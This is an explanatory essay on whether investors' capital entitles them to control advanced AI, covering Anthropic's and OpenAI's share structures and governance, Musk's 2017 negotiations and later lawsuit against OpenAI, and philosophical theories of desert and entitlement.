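# Whether contribution or capital entitles investors to control over advanced AI systems

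## What investors in AI supply and what control they receive

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do much of the work people do, or more, so whoever directs it gains large economic or political power. A few companies develop the most capable systems, called frontier models. Google and Meta can fund much of this work from the profits of older businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no older business to draw on and have raised money from outsiders on a scale that very few companies have attempted.

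People who fund AI sometimes claim a right to direct what their money builds, as Elon Musk did at OpenAI in 2017. Whether they have that right is partly a question about property, desert and legitimate authority, which philosophers have long debated in other forms. It is also a question about company law, which distinguishes several things an investor might get in exchange for money. The most disputed power is decisive control, which is the power to decide what a system is trained to do, who may use it and whether it is released, even when others object.

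### Capital and compute

Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of text, code and other data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Training a frontier model occupies many chips for weeks or months. Experiments that never become products also use compute, as does serving customers, because every request to a finished model runs on the same kind of hardware. Data centres take a long time to build, so developers have to contract for capacity early, based on a guess about future demand.

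Anthropic (2026) announced that its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, the first sale of its shares to the public, brought in about $93.5 billion, of which about $1.9 billion went to existing shareholders who sold stock. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside it. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

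Most of this money backs commitments to future spending rather than paying for work already done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's registration statement, noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it on hand. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, put Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. Mowshowitz reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. At that pace, annual sales would be about $67 billion, slightly less than the payments due in those twelve months, and the full commitments would equal more than thirteen years of sales. Anthropic is counting on growth to meet these commitments, and its investors share the cost if that growth does not come.

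OpenAI has had a harder time raising money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported on December 1, 2026 that the company was seeking no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investor interest fell short. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already raised $11 billion by early November.

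Many of the largest investors are also suppliers. The seven private buyers of Anthropic stock were Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, and as Zinner points out, five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay the rent on it, and now owns about $1 billion of the stock. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached delivery milestones, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts toward that total. Google's $10 billion purchase likewise reduced the financing Anthropic could still request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. Such deals are hard to separate into investment and hardware sales.

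### What an owner owns

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights. The best-known list is from a 1961 essay by the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré, which sets out eleven "incidents" of ownership. They include the rights to use a thing, to manage it (decide who may use it and how), to take the income from it and to sell it, along with a duty not to use it harmfully. One can add the right to exclude other people, which many lawyers treat as central. Different people can hold different rights in the same thing. A landlord who lets a house keeps the income and the right to sell, while the tenant can live there and exclude strangers, and often the landlord too.

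A company divides the bundle of ownership rights in a more complicated way. The company owns the model weights, or holds the rights in them, and its managers decide how to use them and whom to exclude. A shareholder owns a share, which typically includes a claim on whatever profits the company distributes, a right to sell that claim, and a vote. Owning stock in Anthropic does not give anyone the right to copy Claude or to use it without paying. The common remark that investors "own the AI" is therefore imprecise, and it tends to imply that they have a right to manage the AI as well as a right to income.

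Companies can also separate voting rights from rights to income. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
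| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

By Zinner's figures, which exclude the underwriters' extra shares, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the stock after the offering and Google held 13.4 percent. Each stake was worth around $200 billion at the offer price, but neither carries a vote on general matters.

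The seven suppliers paid $83 for each nonvoting Class N share, the same price the public paid for voting Class A shares. The equal price is only weak evidence that investors placed no value on the vote. Class N shares become Class A when their holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, and Class A votes cannot defeat the founders' 50.1 percent anyway. The suppliers may also have had commercial reasons for buying that had little to do with the stock.

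### How money becomes control

In the simplest kind of company, each share carries one vote. Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Anyone who buys more than half the shares can therefore choose the board and, through it, the management. Shareholders rarely vote directly on what the company makes.

Dual-class shares weaken the link between how much capital shareholders supply and how many votes they get. Suppose each founder share carries ten votes and every other share carries one. If the founders own a fraction *s* of all the shares, they have a majority of the votes when 10*s* > 1 − *s*, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined with just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9 percent. With *k* votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1).

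Dual-class share structures are becoming more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones trailed slightly. This is weak evidence that founder control improves performance, because founders who can insist on such terms are likely to run the companies investors most want to own.

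Before a company lists its shares publicly, investors usually negotiate for control. They may ask for the right to name a director or to veto certain steps, such as issuing new stock. Anthropic's investors had limited forms of both. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post from October, describes a seven-member board on which holders of voting preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected one director. Certain issues of new stock triggered anti-dilution protections for existing holders if that director did not approve them. Earlier versions of the charter went further and required approval from either that director or 61 percent of the board for matters listed in a secret agreement.

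Some companies also change what directors owe to shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, they must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubts that these duties constrain directors much, because the affected people have no right to sue and, when shareholders sue, courts defer to any balance the directors struck with care and without a conflict of interest. The form protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make other directors do so.

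### The main companies in December 2026

Anthropic's Class F share belongs to a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, together a little over 9 percent of Anthropic at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of that equity. Ten-vote shares would not remain in force after those gifts, because the founders' remaining stake of roughly 2 percent would be far below the threshold. The Class F share carries a fixed 50.1 percent of the votes regardless of how much stock the founders own, and new stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

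The founders' share decides three board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It has five places, one of them empty at the time of the filing, and the trustees choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. *Amoral Drift* reports that, according to the company's lawyers, Anthropic and large long-term stockholders can sue to enforce the agreement. The chapter objects that stockholders have strong reason to sue trustees who hurt profits but very little reason to sue trustees who let a profitable but unsafe product through.

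The listing left investors with less formal control than before. The founders' share now determines who fills three seats, including the one that preferred stockholders used to fill. Investors had some part in this, since The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together.

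Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes how the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers. Even if outside shareholders had the votes, they would need more than one annual election to replace such a board.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm to raise capital. Investors in that arm, including Microsoft, agreed to cap their profits at up to one hundred times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised the arm as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation.

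*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove every director. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that power. The holders of the other 74 percent therefore have most of the money at stake but no right to name anyone to the board. They may have some power to remove directors, because the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who had campaigned against the original plan, describes the nonprofit's right to hire directors as exclusive but its right to fire them as non-exclusive. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board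 in September 2026 and attends the company's meetings without a vote.

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO. The company said it wanted to do some things that are "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no trust or foundation above the board, and their founders dominate the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, giving him a majority of the votes with well under a fifth of the equity. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a similar class of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and have roughly half the votes between them. Alphabet has also issued a third class of shares with no vote. Outside shareholders in either company gain little say by investing more money. This is a current issue at Meta, which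 was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its AI expansion, according to an October 2026 KSL headline.

SpaceX took over Musk's AI company, xAI, early in 2026 and then sought investors as what O'Brien calls an AI-focused space company. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, reported in June that SpaceX's shares were due to begin trading that week. According to regulatory filings from before the merger, Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 79 percent of its votes.

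### Leverage without votes

Outside investors' votes give them very little control at any of these companies. But a company that badly needs something may do what the supplier wants, whether or not the supplier has a vote. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the fullest legal treatment of this problem, examines companies that give formal control to financially disinterested outsiders such as Anthropic's trustees. Investors, big technology partners or founders can still have significant influence over those outsiders if they control money, computing power or know-how. Even a trustee with perfect motives might give in if the company would otherwise fail.

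In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had full legal authority to do. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, which was both a major investor and a supplier of computing power. Four days later Altman was set to return, and most of the directors responsible soon left. *Amoral Drift* concludes that the designers of these companies guarded against the wrong people. They weakened ordinary shareholders, which left power with "superstakeholders", meaning suppliers and staff who hold large stakes in future profits.

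The OpenAI episode shows that a board can lose even when it holds every formal right, but it is less clear that capital defeated it. A commenter on the 2024 forum post *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* wrote that Microsoft seemed to have no formal power over OpenAI, and that its power came from a credible offer to hire the staff. That offer would have given Microsoft little power if the staff had been unwilling to leave. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about AI safety, so the case does not show investors overriding a safety decision.

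Contracts provide steadier leverage than a crisis does. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* notes that Microsoft may use OpenAI's models until 2032, a right that does not depend on any vote. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if the rent goes unpaid. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. Anthropic's cash reserves give it some room to refuse a lender, but less room to refuse a chip supplier, because it can only buy chips if somebody has them to sell.

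Weiss is sceptical of profit caps. A cap on dividends restrains investors who mainly want profit, but big technology companies often invest to get early access to new systems or to find customers for their own products, and a cap doesn't affect those motives. It may also make owners more wary of financial risk, including the risk of giving up income now for stricter safety standards that might pay off later. Unusual structures may deter investors and talented staff. That last risk looks smaller after November 2026, when investors paid nearly $120 billion for Anthropic stock with almost no control attached, though Anthropic was so sought after that it is a poor guide to the terms other companies could get.

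### Which decisions, and whose

Decisive control over an AI company is worth arguing about because whoever holds it decides what to train a model to do and what to train it to refuse. They also decide whether to release the finished model to everyone, sell it to selected customers or keep it for internal use, and whether to pause instead of training the next one. A company that keeps a model internal can use it to work on building its successor. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to speed up AI development, and notes that the company does not propose to slow down unless the whole industry does.

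At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's procedure is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on whether a model is safe to release. Law professors Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Anthropic already has one, which currently has two members, both directors. None of these procedures gives investors a vote on a release.

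An investor might be owed different things. One is a return, either a share of the profits or a gain on selling the stock. Shareholders are residual claimants, meaning they receive what is left after everyone with a fixed claim has been paid. Amazon has a very large claim of this kind at Anthropic but no general vote. An investor might also be owed control of the firm, meaning the power to choose its directors and managers. The founders' Class F share gives them the power to fill three board seats but no right to profits.

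The last is power over people outside the firm. Releasing a model can change what work is worth paying for and what crimes someone can commit with a laptop, and these changes affect people who hold no stock in the firm and signed no contract with it. Control of a firm that builds advanced AI brings much of this power, so the two are easy to confuse. But a right to run a company is a right against its other shareholders, its managers and its staff, who agreed to its rules when they bought the stock or took the job. A claim to direct what happens to everyone else would need further justification.

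## The argument from contribution to control

### The 2017 negotiations at OpenAI

In 2017 the founders of OpenAI had to settle who would own a new company, who would run it, and who would direct the AI it built. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations, and Elon Musk was its largest donor. Early that year the founders concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people, would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. By summer they agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever then spent about six weeks negotiating its terms.

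According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said that he "needed and deserved majority equity", and wanted full control because going without it had hurt him before. The wording is OpenAI's, from a blog post answering one of Musk's court filings a few months before their trial. In an account of the same talks published thirteen months earlier, OpenAI (2024) gave a different reason for the equity, saying that Musk did not care about the shares for himself and just needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Needing money for another project is no reason to think one deserves it, so it is uncertain how far Musk himself argued from what he deserved.

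Musk described the control he wanted in an email of September 13. Investors in the first funding round, of whom Musk would be by far the largest, would appoint four directors. Ordinary shareholders would elect three more, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to twelve members, or to sixteen if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of sixteen, Musk would have a quarter of the votes, which was the smallest share he would be comfortable with.

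Musk's control might not have been temporary, because the plan in the same email did not oblige him to give it up. Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, two objections would have blocked a new director, so Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority for as long as he liked. However, the email was a rough sketch by someone who described himself as very tired, and later investors might have refused to put in money without a board seat.

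On September 20, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record. Sutskever and Brockman objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though he had told them he did not want such control. They did not dispute what Musk had contributed, and they were willing to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that would keep him. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that it would matter little once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then be much more important than any individual. They also admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they expected their own equity to be good enough.

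Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". He left the board in February 2018.

At the 2026 trial, Musk presented initial control as an ordinary consequence of paying. Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that if he was providing almost all the money for a for-profit, "it seems like initial control would make sense". He called the 2017 talks brainstorming. Newsday (2026) reported that he compared the plan to Tesla, where he once had a majority stake and now has about 15 percent. The comparison gives his argument little support, since he was still Tesla's chief executive when he made it.

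Altman told the jury that Musk first suggested taking 90 percent of the equity and later lowered his demand, but never below a majority, according to DW. Altman also testified that Musk made only a vague promise to let his share shrink, and that he did not believe Musk would keep it (Quartz, 2026). Both men had an interest in the outcome of the case. The September email supports Musk's claim that he proposed only initial control, but it also shows that Altman had good reason to doubt Musk would give up that control.

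### A donation and a late lawsuit

Musk donated his money to OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes quarterly gifts and the rent on an office building, and quotes Musk's total of $38 million "in strict monetary terms". When OpenAI launched in 2015, it announced that Musk would eventually give as much as $1 billion. Musk testified that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him.

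Some news reports, such as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), describe the $38 million as an investment. But an investor gets shares or a promise of repayment in exchange, while a donor gives the money up for a purpose. By OpenAI's account, it offered Musk equity several times after setting up its for-profit arm in 2019, and he declined. Brockman, who stayed, testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. So OpenAI refused Musk control but was apparently willing to give him a financial return.

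Musk's 2017 demand, however, rested on more than his past gifts. He expected to supply most of the new company's first round of investment, so he was also setting terms for money he had not yet paid. A founder can turn down such an offer without denying that the investor's money is valuable.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. He asked the court to award up to $134 billion in damages to OpenAI's charitable arm, remove both men, and undo the for-profit conversion. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*),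 and according to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about timing. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

Even a ruling on the merits of Musk's suit would have done little to settle whether funding AI entitles someone to control it. The suit was about whether a donor can hold a charity to its stated purpose, and winning such a case doesn't give the donor the right to run the charity.

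### The argument in four premises

Musk's position in 2017 suggests a general argument that any large investor in AI could use:

1. Investors contributed more than anyone else to an advanced AI system.
2. Those who contribute most to a joint product deserve the most from it.
3. What they deserve is control, and not only a financial return.
4. The control they deserve may extend to decisions that bind people outside the company.

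Therefore, investors deserve decisive control over advanced AI, including over decisions that bind outsiders.

Musk never put the argument this way, and he told his co-founders that he did not want to control the final AGI. But the argument's conclusion depends on all four premises.

If investors did not contribute most, the argument's other premises would give control to whoever did, perhaps the researchers. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes notes from August 2017 by Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and the others. According to the notes, Brockman leaned towards an equal split of the equity and pointed out that Sutskever had in a sense contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google. Brockman's own notes from that November record Musk's complaint that he was supplying 70 percent of the cash. Both could be right, because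 Musk's figure was a share of the cash alone and left out contributions such as Sutskever's forgone earnings.

The ranking of contributors can also change. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $12 billion later, together about 340 times what Musk gave. If control belongs to the largest contributor, Musk's claim would have passed to Microsoft. A defender of the argument could say that early money counts for more because the project might have failed without it. That may be true, but it requires measuring contributions by more than their dollar amount.

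Contribution also does not establish desert without a further premise. Parents who pay for most of a surgeon's training contribute a great deal to the surgeon's career, but few people think the parents deserve most of the surgeon's income. Philosophers disagree about whether contribution is a basis for desert at all. If it is not, investors may still be owed gratitude, or repayment on the agreed terms, but the size of their contribution does not entitle them to most of what results.

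Without the premise about control, the argument supports only a large financial return. Someone can consistently think that Amazon deserves a reward for investing in Anthropic and that its nonvoting stock is all the reward it deserves.

Control is also harder to divide than money. Someone who supplied 70 percent of the cash can receive 70 percent of the profits, but with 70 percent of the votes they would win every majority vote. So even if contributors deserve influence in proportion to what they put in, the largest one does not necessarily deserve decisive control. Musk asked for four of seven board seats, or 57 percent, and Zilis understood him to want between 50 and 60 percent of the equity. Both were less than his share of the cash, but a board majority would still have been enough to settle any ordinary board decision.

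The premise about outsiders worried Sutskever and Brockman. They were ready to accept Musk as the majority owner and to let him fire them, but they rejected a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. Altman gave a similar reason at the trial, testifying that no one person should control AGI "no matter how good their intents are". This objection is compatible with Musk having contributed most and deserving to run a company. The owner of a chemical plant can choose its managers and products but has no right to decide how much of its waste ends up in the drinking water of the town downstream.

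Without the premise about outsiders, investors have at most a claim to run the company within limits that somebody else may set. A defender might reply that the premise is unnecessary, because whoever controls an AI company will in practice decide what it releases. Sutskever and Brockman made much the same prediction, and it is probably right. But a prediction about who will have power doesn't show what investors deserve. If controlling the company brings power over everyone else, that could equally be a reason to limit that control.

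### Versions that do without desert

People are often entitled to things they do not deserve. A lottery winner has done nothing to merit the prize, but the organisers still have to pay. An investor can similarly claim control as property. The best-known defender of this kind of argument is the philosopher Robert Nozick. It does not depend on who contributed most, but the investor must show that the sellers had a right to the control they sold and that the investor acquired it fairly.

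In this version, a claim to control depends largely on what people signed. The other founders refused Musk's terms, so he had no claim to control. If they had accepted, he would have had one whether or not he deserved it. The same reasoning favours Anthropic's founders over its investors, because the investors bought their stock on terms that leave the founders with a majority of the general vote. A company can sell votes in its own affairs, but it is harder to say whether a sale can give investors authority over people outside the company, who have sold nothing. An investor who wants to bind those people has to argue that owning a model includes the right to use it in ways that change their lives, even if they object.

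Other investors appeal to risk. As residual claimants, shareholders lose first when a company does badly, and control lets them protect themselves against managers who might waste their money. Musk's complaints fit this argument better than the argument from desert. He said that he had suffered before from lacking control, and he feared that his money would pay for somebody else's startup. The argument works only if those who bear this kind of risk should control the decisions that create it, and if a higher return or a better contract would not be enough. It applies poorly to Musk's past donations, since a donor does not get the money back even if the project succeeds.

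If exposure to loss gives investors a claim to control, it also gives one to people who could lose their jobs to an AI system or be harmed in an accident involving it. Unlike investors, these people did not choose the risk and may not be paid for bearing it. Investors who base their claim on risk therefore have to explain why only investment losses count.

*Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* quotes Musk as saying that, besides supplying most of the capital, he needed to make sure OpenAI "would go in the right direction". This second reason appeals to good results rather than to what he deserved for paying. It depends on the factual premise that control by investors leads to better decisions than control by founders, trustees or public authorities would.

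One reason to believe that premise is that a particular investor has good judgement. The other founders took this possibility seriously. According to Zilis's notes, they would accept Musk having more control if he spent more time on OpenAI, but not if he spent less, because they feared he would not know enough to decide correctly. Zilis thought they might accept him having nearly full control if he spent five to ten hours a week on it. But judgement belongs to a person and does not pass to whoever gets the shares next. Altman testified that when someone asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI after his death, Musk said he might pass it to his children. Musk's judgement would not give his children a claim to control it.

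Another argument for investor control is that investors will not fund advanced AI without it, but OpenAI's history is evidence against this. In December 2018 Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they needed to raise billions a year immediately "or forget it". Microsoft invested its first billion the next year, while the nonprofit still governed the company. OpenAI had to offer investors a share of profits to raise money on that scale, which suggests that they required a return but not formal control. This is only one case, and Microsoft supplied computing power, which gave it leverage that an ordinary shareholder would lack.

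Investors' interests may also lead to worse decisions. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Musk had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that a for-profit OpenAI would attract investors who "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla instead, which would have replaced outside investors with a company that had its own shareholders. Sutskever and Brockman had already raised the concern that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission.

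If investor control did produce the best results for everyone, outsiders would have a reason to welcome it, which neither property nor financial risk gives them. That reason would still leave open whether making good decisions for people gives someone the right to make them. The argument would also favour investors only while they made better decisions than anyone else. If a board of trustees or a public agency did better, it would have the stronger claim to control, even if it had invested no money.

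## Desert and what supplying capital can earn

The idea that the largest contributor should get the most from a joint product is an idea about desert. Most later writers on desert start from the analysis that the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1970) gave in *Justice and Personal Desert*. He argued that when a person deserves something, some fact about that person must be the reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is the person, M is what the person deserves, and B is the fact that makes the person deserve it, called the desert basis. For example, a student deserves a high grade in virtue of having done good work. The claim at issue here is that an investor deserves decisive control in virtue of having supplied the capital.

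A person can deserve something without being entitled to it, and the reverse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich, vicious grandchild. Another grandchild, who is poor and always treated him well, may deserve some of the money but is entitled to none. An investor whose contract grants no votes might similarly claim to deserve some.

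Philosophers commonly place two restrictions on the basis for desert, and both cause problems for investors. The basis must be a fact about the person making the claim, so someone who buys an early backer's shares gets the votes but not the backer's desert. The basis must also already exist when the person is said to deserve something. Most writers accept this second principle, although some have offered counterexamples. If it holds, Musk could not have deserved control of a new company in 2017 for money he had not yet put into it, and at most would have come to deserve it later.

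### Contribution, effort and compensation

Theories of economic desert disagree about whether people deserve income for what they contribute, for how hard they try, or as compensation for the sacrifices their work requires. Approving a transfer of a billion dollars takes little more effort than approving a million, so under an effort theory the largest investors deserve barely more than smaller ones. Under a compensation theory, investors deserve to get back what they gave up, perhaps with interest, but they don't deserve more if the company becomes enormously valuable. Only contribution seems able to support a claim that grows with both the size of the investment and the success of the product.

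The most direct defence of investors on this basis is the philosopher Stephen Kershnar's *Giving Capitalists Their Due* (2005), which argues that capitalists generally deserve their profits and losses for what they add to or take from other people's welfare. Kershnar uses everyday cases to argue that desert depends on contribution rather than effort. If two builders do the same job and the abler one finds it easier, it seems wrong to pay the less able one more for having struggled. Likewise, a worker may accomplish ten times as much in ten hours with a mechanical digger as another does in fifty hours with a shovel, and most people would not mind if the first earned considerably more.

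The digger example gives investors less support than it might seem to, because Kershnar does not say who owns the digger. If the operator rented it, somebody else supplied the machine, and the example leaves open whether the extra money should go to the operator or the owner.

The political philosopher David Miller offers a more general defence of market desert in *Principles of Social Justice*. He argues that what buyers will pay for a product is some indication of how much good it does them. In a competitive market, a producer's income roughly follows the value of what the producer supplies, so people can deserve much of what the market pays them. How well prices measure anyone's contribution is a separate and difficult question. Miller was not setting out to defend capitalists in particular, and had argued in his 1989 book *Market, State, and Community* for market socialism, in which workers'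 cooperatives compete for customers and hire capital from outside.

Olsaretti (2009), in *Productive contributions and deserved market rewards*, calls Miller's version of the argument the most sophisticated and divides it into three premises: that contribution is a plausible basis for desert, that distribution according to contribution is just, and that market incomes reflect contribution. Her main reservations are about the second premise. She also doubts the third, and she finds the first less obvious than people suppose, though she does not reject it.

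One reason to share those reservations is that people have very unequal chances to contribute. Only people with billions of dollars can contribute billions to an AI company, so a rule that rewards such contributions shuts most people out. Kershnar answers that desert is not comparative. Just as the punishment a criminal deserves does not depend on the sentences other criminals received, what a capitalist deserves does not depend on other people's opportunities. This is a reasonable answer about profits, but control of a company is comparative, because one party can gain a majority of the votes only if everyone else is in the minority. The others can therefore fairly ask why they had no chance to earn control.

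### Rawls and undeserved advantages

The best-known attack on economic desert is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). Rawls argues that nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they were born into, and that even the character that lets someone work hard depends largely on a fortunate upbringing. How much a person's work contributes also depends on supply and demand, and singers do not become less deserving when they lose their voice or fewer people want to hear them.

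Rawls concludes that a just economy should not aim to reward moral desert. That would be like establishing property in order to punish thieves. People acquire legitimate expectations by doing what fair rules encourage them to do, and others must honour those expectations. High pay exists to cover the costs of training and to draw people to where they are most useful. By the same reasoning, investors should receive whatever return fair rules promised them. Since those rules are not meant to recognise merit, investors given nonvoting stock could not object that the rule fails to recognise theirs.

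Kershnar replies that Rawls's argument seems to assume that a person who does not deserve some advantage cannot deserve anything that the advantage makes possible. On that assumption nobody could deserve anything, because nobody deserves to have been born or to have air to breathe. Kershnar thinks a person can deserve something if the basis for deserving it is substantially under their control. Wu makes a similar point about effort in a thesis replying to Rawls, arguing that what matters is that someone made the effort, not how they came to be able to make it.

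This is a good reply for a talented surgeon, whose gift helps nobody until the surgeon operates. It is less useful to someone whose advantage is money, which can earn a return without further work by its owner. Even if Kershnar is right about talent, an investor still needs to explain what they did to deserve the return.

### What the supplier of capital does

The usual answer is that supplying capital involves saving, judgement and giving up other uses of the capital. Someone has to save money before anyone can invest it, and someone has to choose among projects, most of which look uncertain at the time. OpenAI, for example, had no major product when Microsoft first invested in it. Capital used in one place is also unavailable elsewhere. Google could use the computing capacity it sells to Anthropic to train its own models.

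David Schweickart, in *Neoclassical Shenanigans* (2012), an extract from his 2002 book *After Capitalism*, objects that none of this follows from owning capital. He imagines ten workers who grow a hundred bushels of corn on five acres that belong to somebody else. Even if an economist calculates that labour accounts for sixty bushels and land for forty, that does not show that the landowner should get the forty. In the economist's model the landowner does not supervise, invent anything or decide what to plant. If the ten workers farmed the land as a collective, they would keep all hundred bushels, and nobody would think they owed forty to the land. The landowner only lets other people use the land, and Schweickart argues that "granting permission" is not a productive activity. After the harvest the landowner still has the land, whereas the workers' labour is gone. Schweickart thinks the same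 is true of capital.

This is a convincing objection to rewarding ownership alone, but it does not apply to every investor, because Schweickart accepts that landlords and capitalists often do useful work as well. Kershnar defines a capitalist as someone who both owns a business's assets and organises production, choosing what to produce, when and how much. Much of the profit he defends comes from noticing that a business is using resources badly and moving them to a better use. The two philosophers are therefore partly talking about different people. A backer who recruits researchers and questions the business plan is organising production, while a fund that buys nonvoting stock at the offer price is closer to granting permission.

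The comparison with land is also imperfect for AI, because a training run uses up the money spent on it, and chips wear out or become obsolete. An investor may lose the money, which is one reason some defenders of investors appeal to risk instead. But if the company succeeds, the investor holds stock worth more than the original sum and can keep collecting returns without doing anything more, much as the landowner does.

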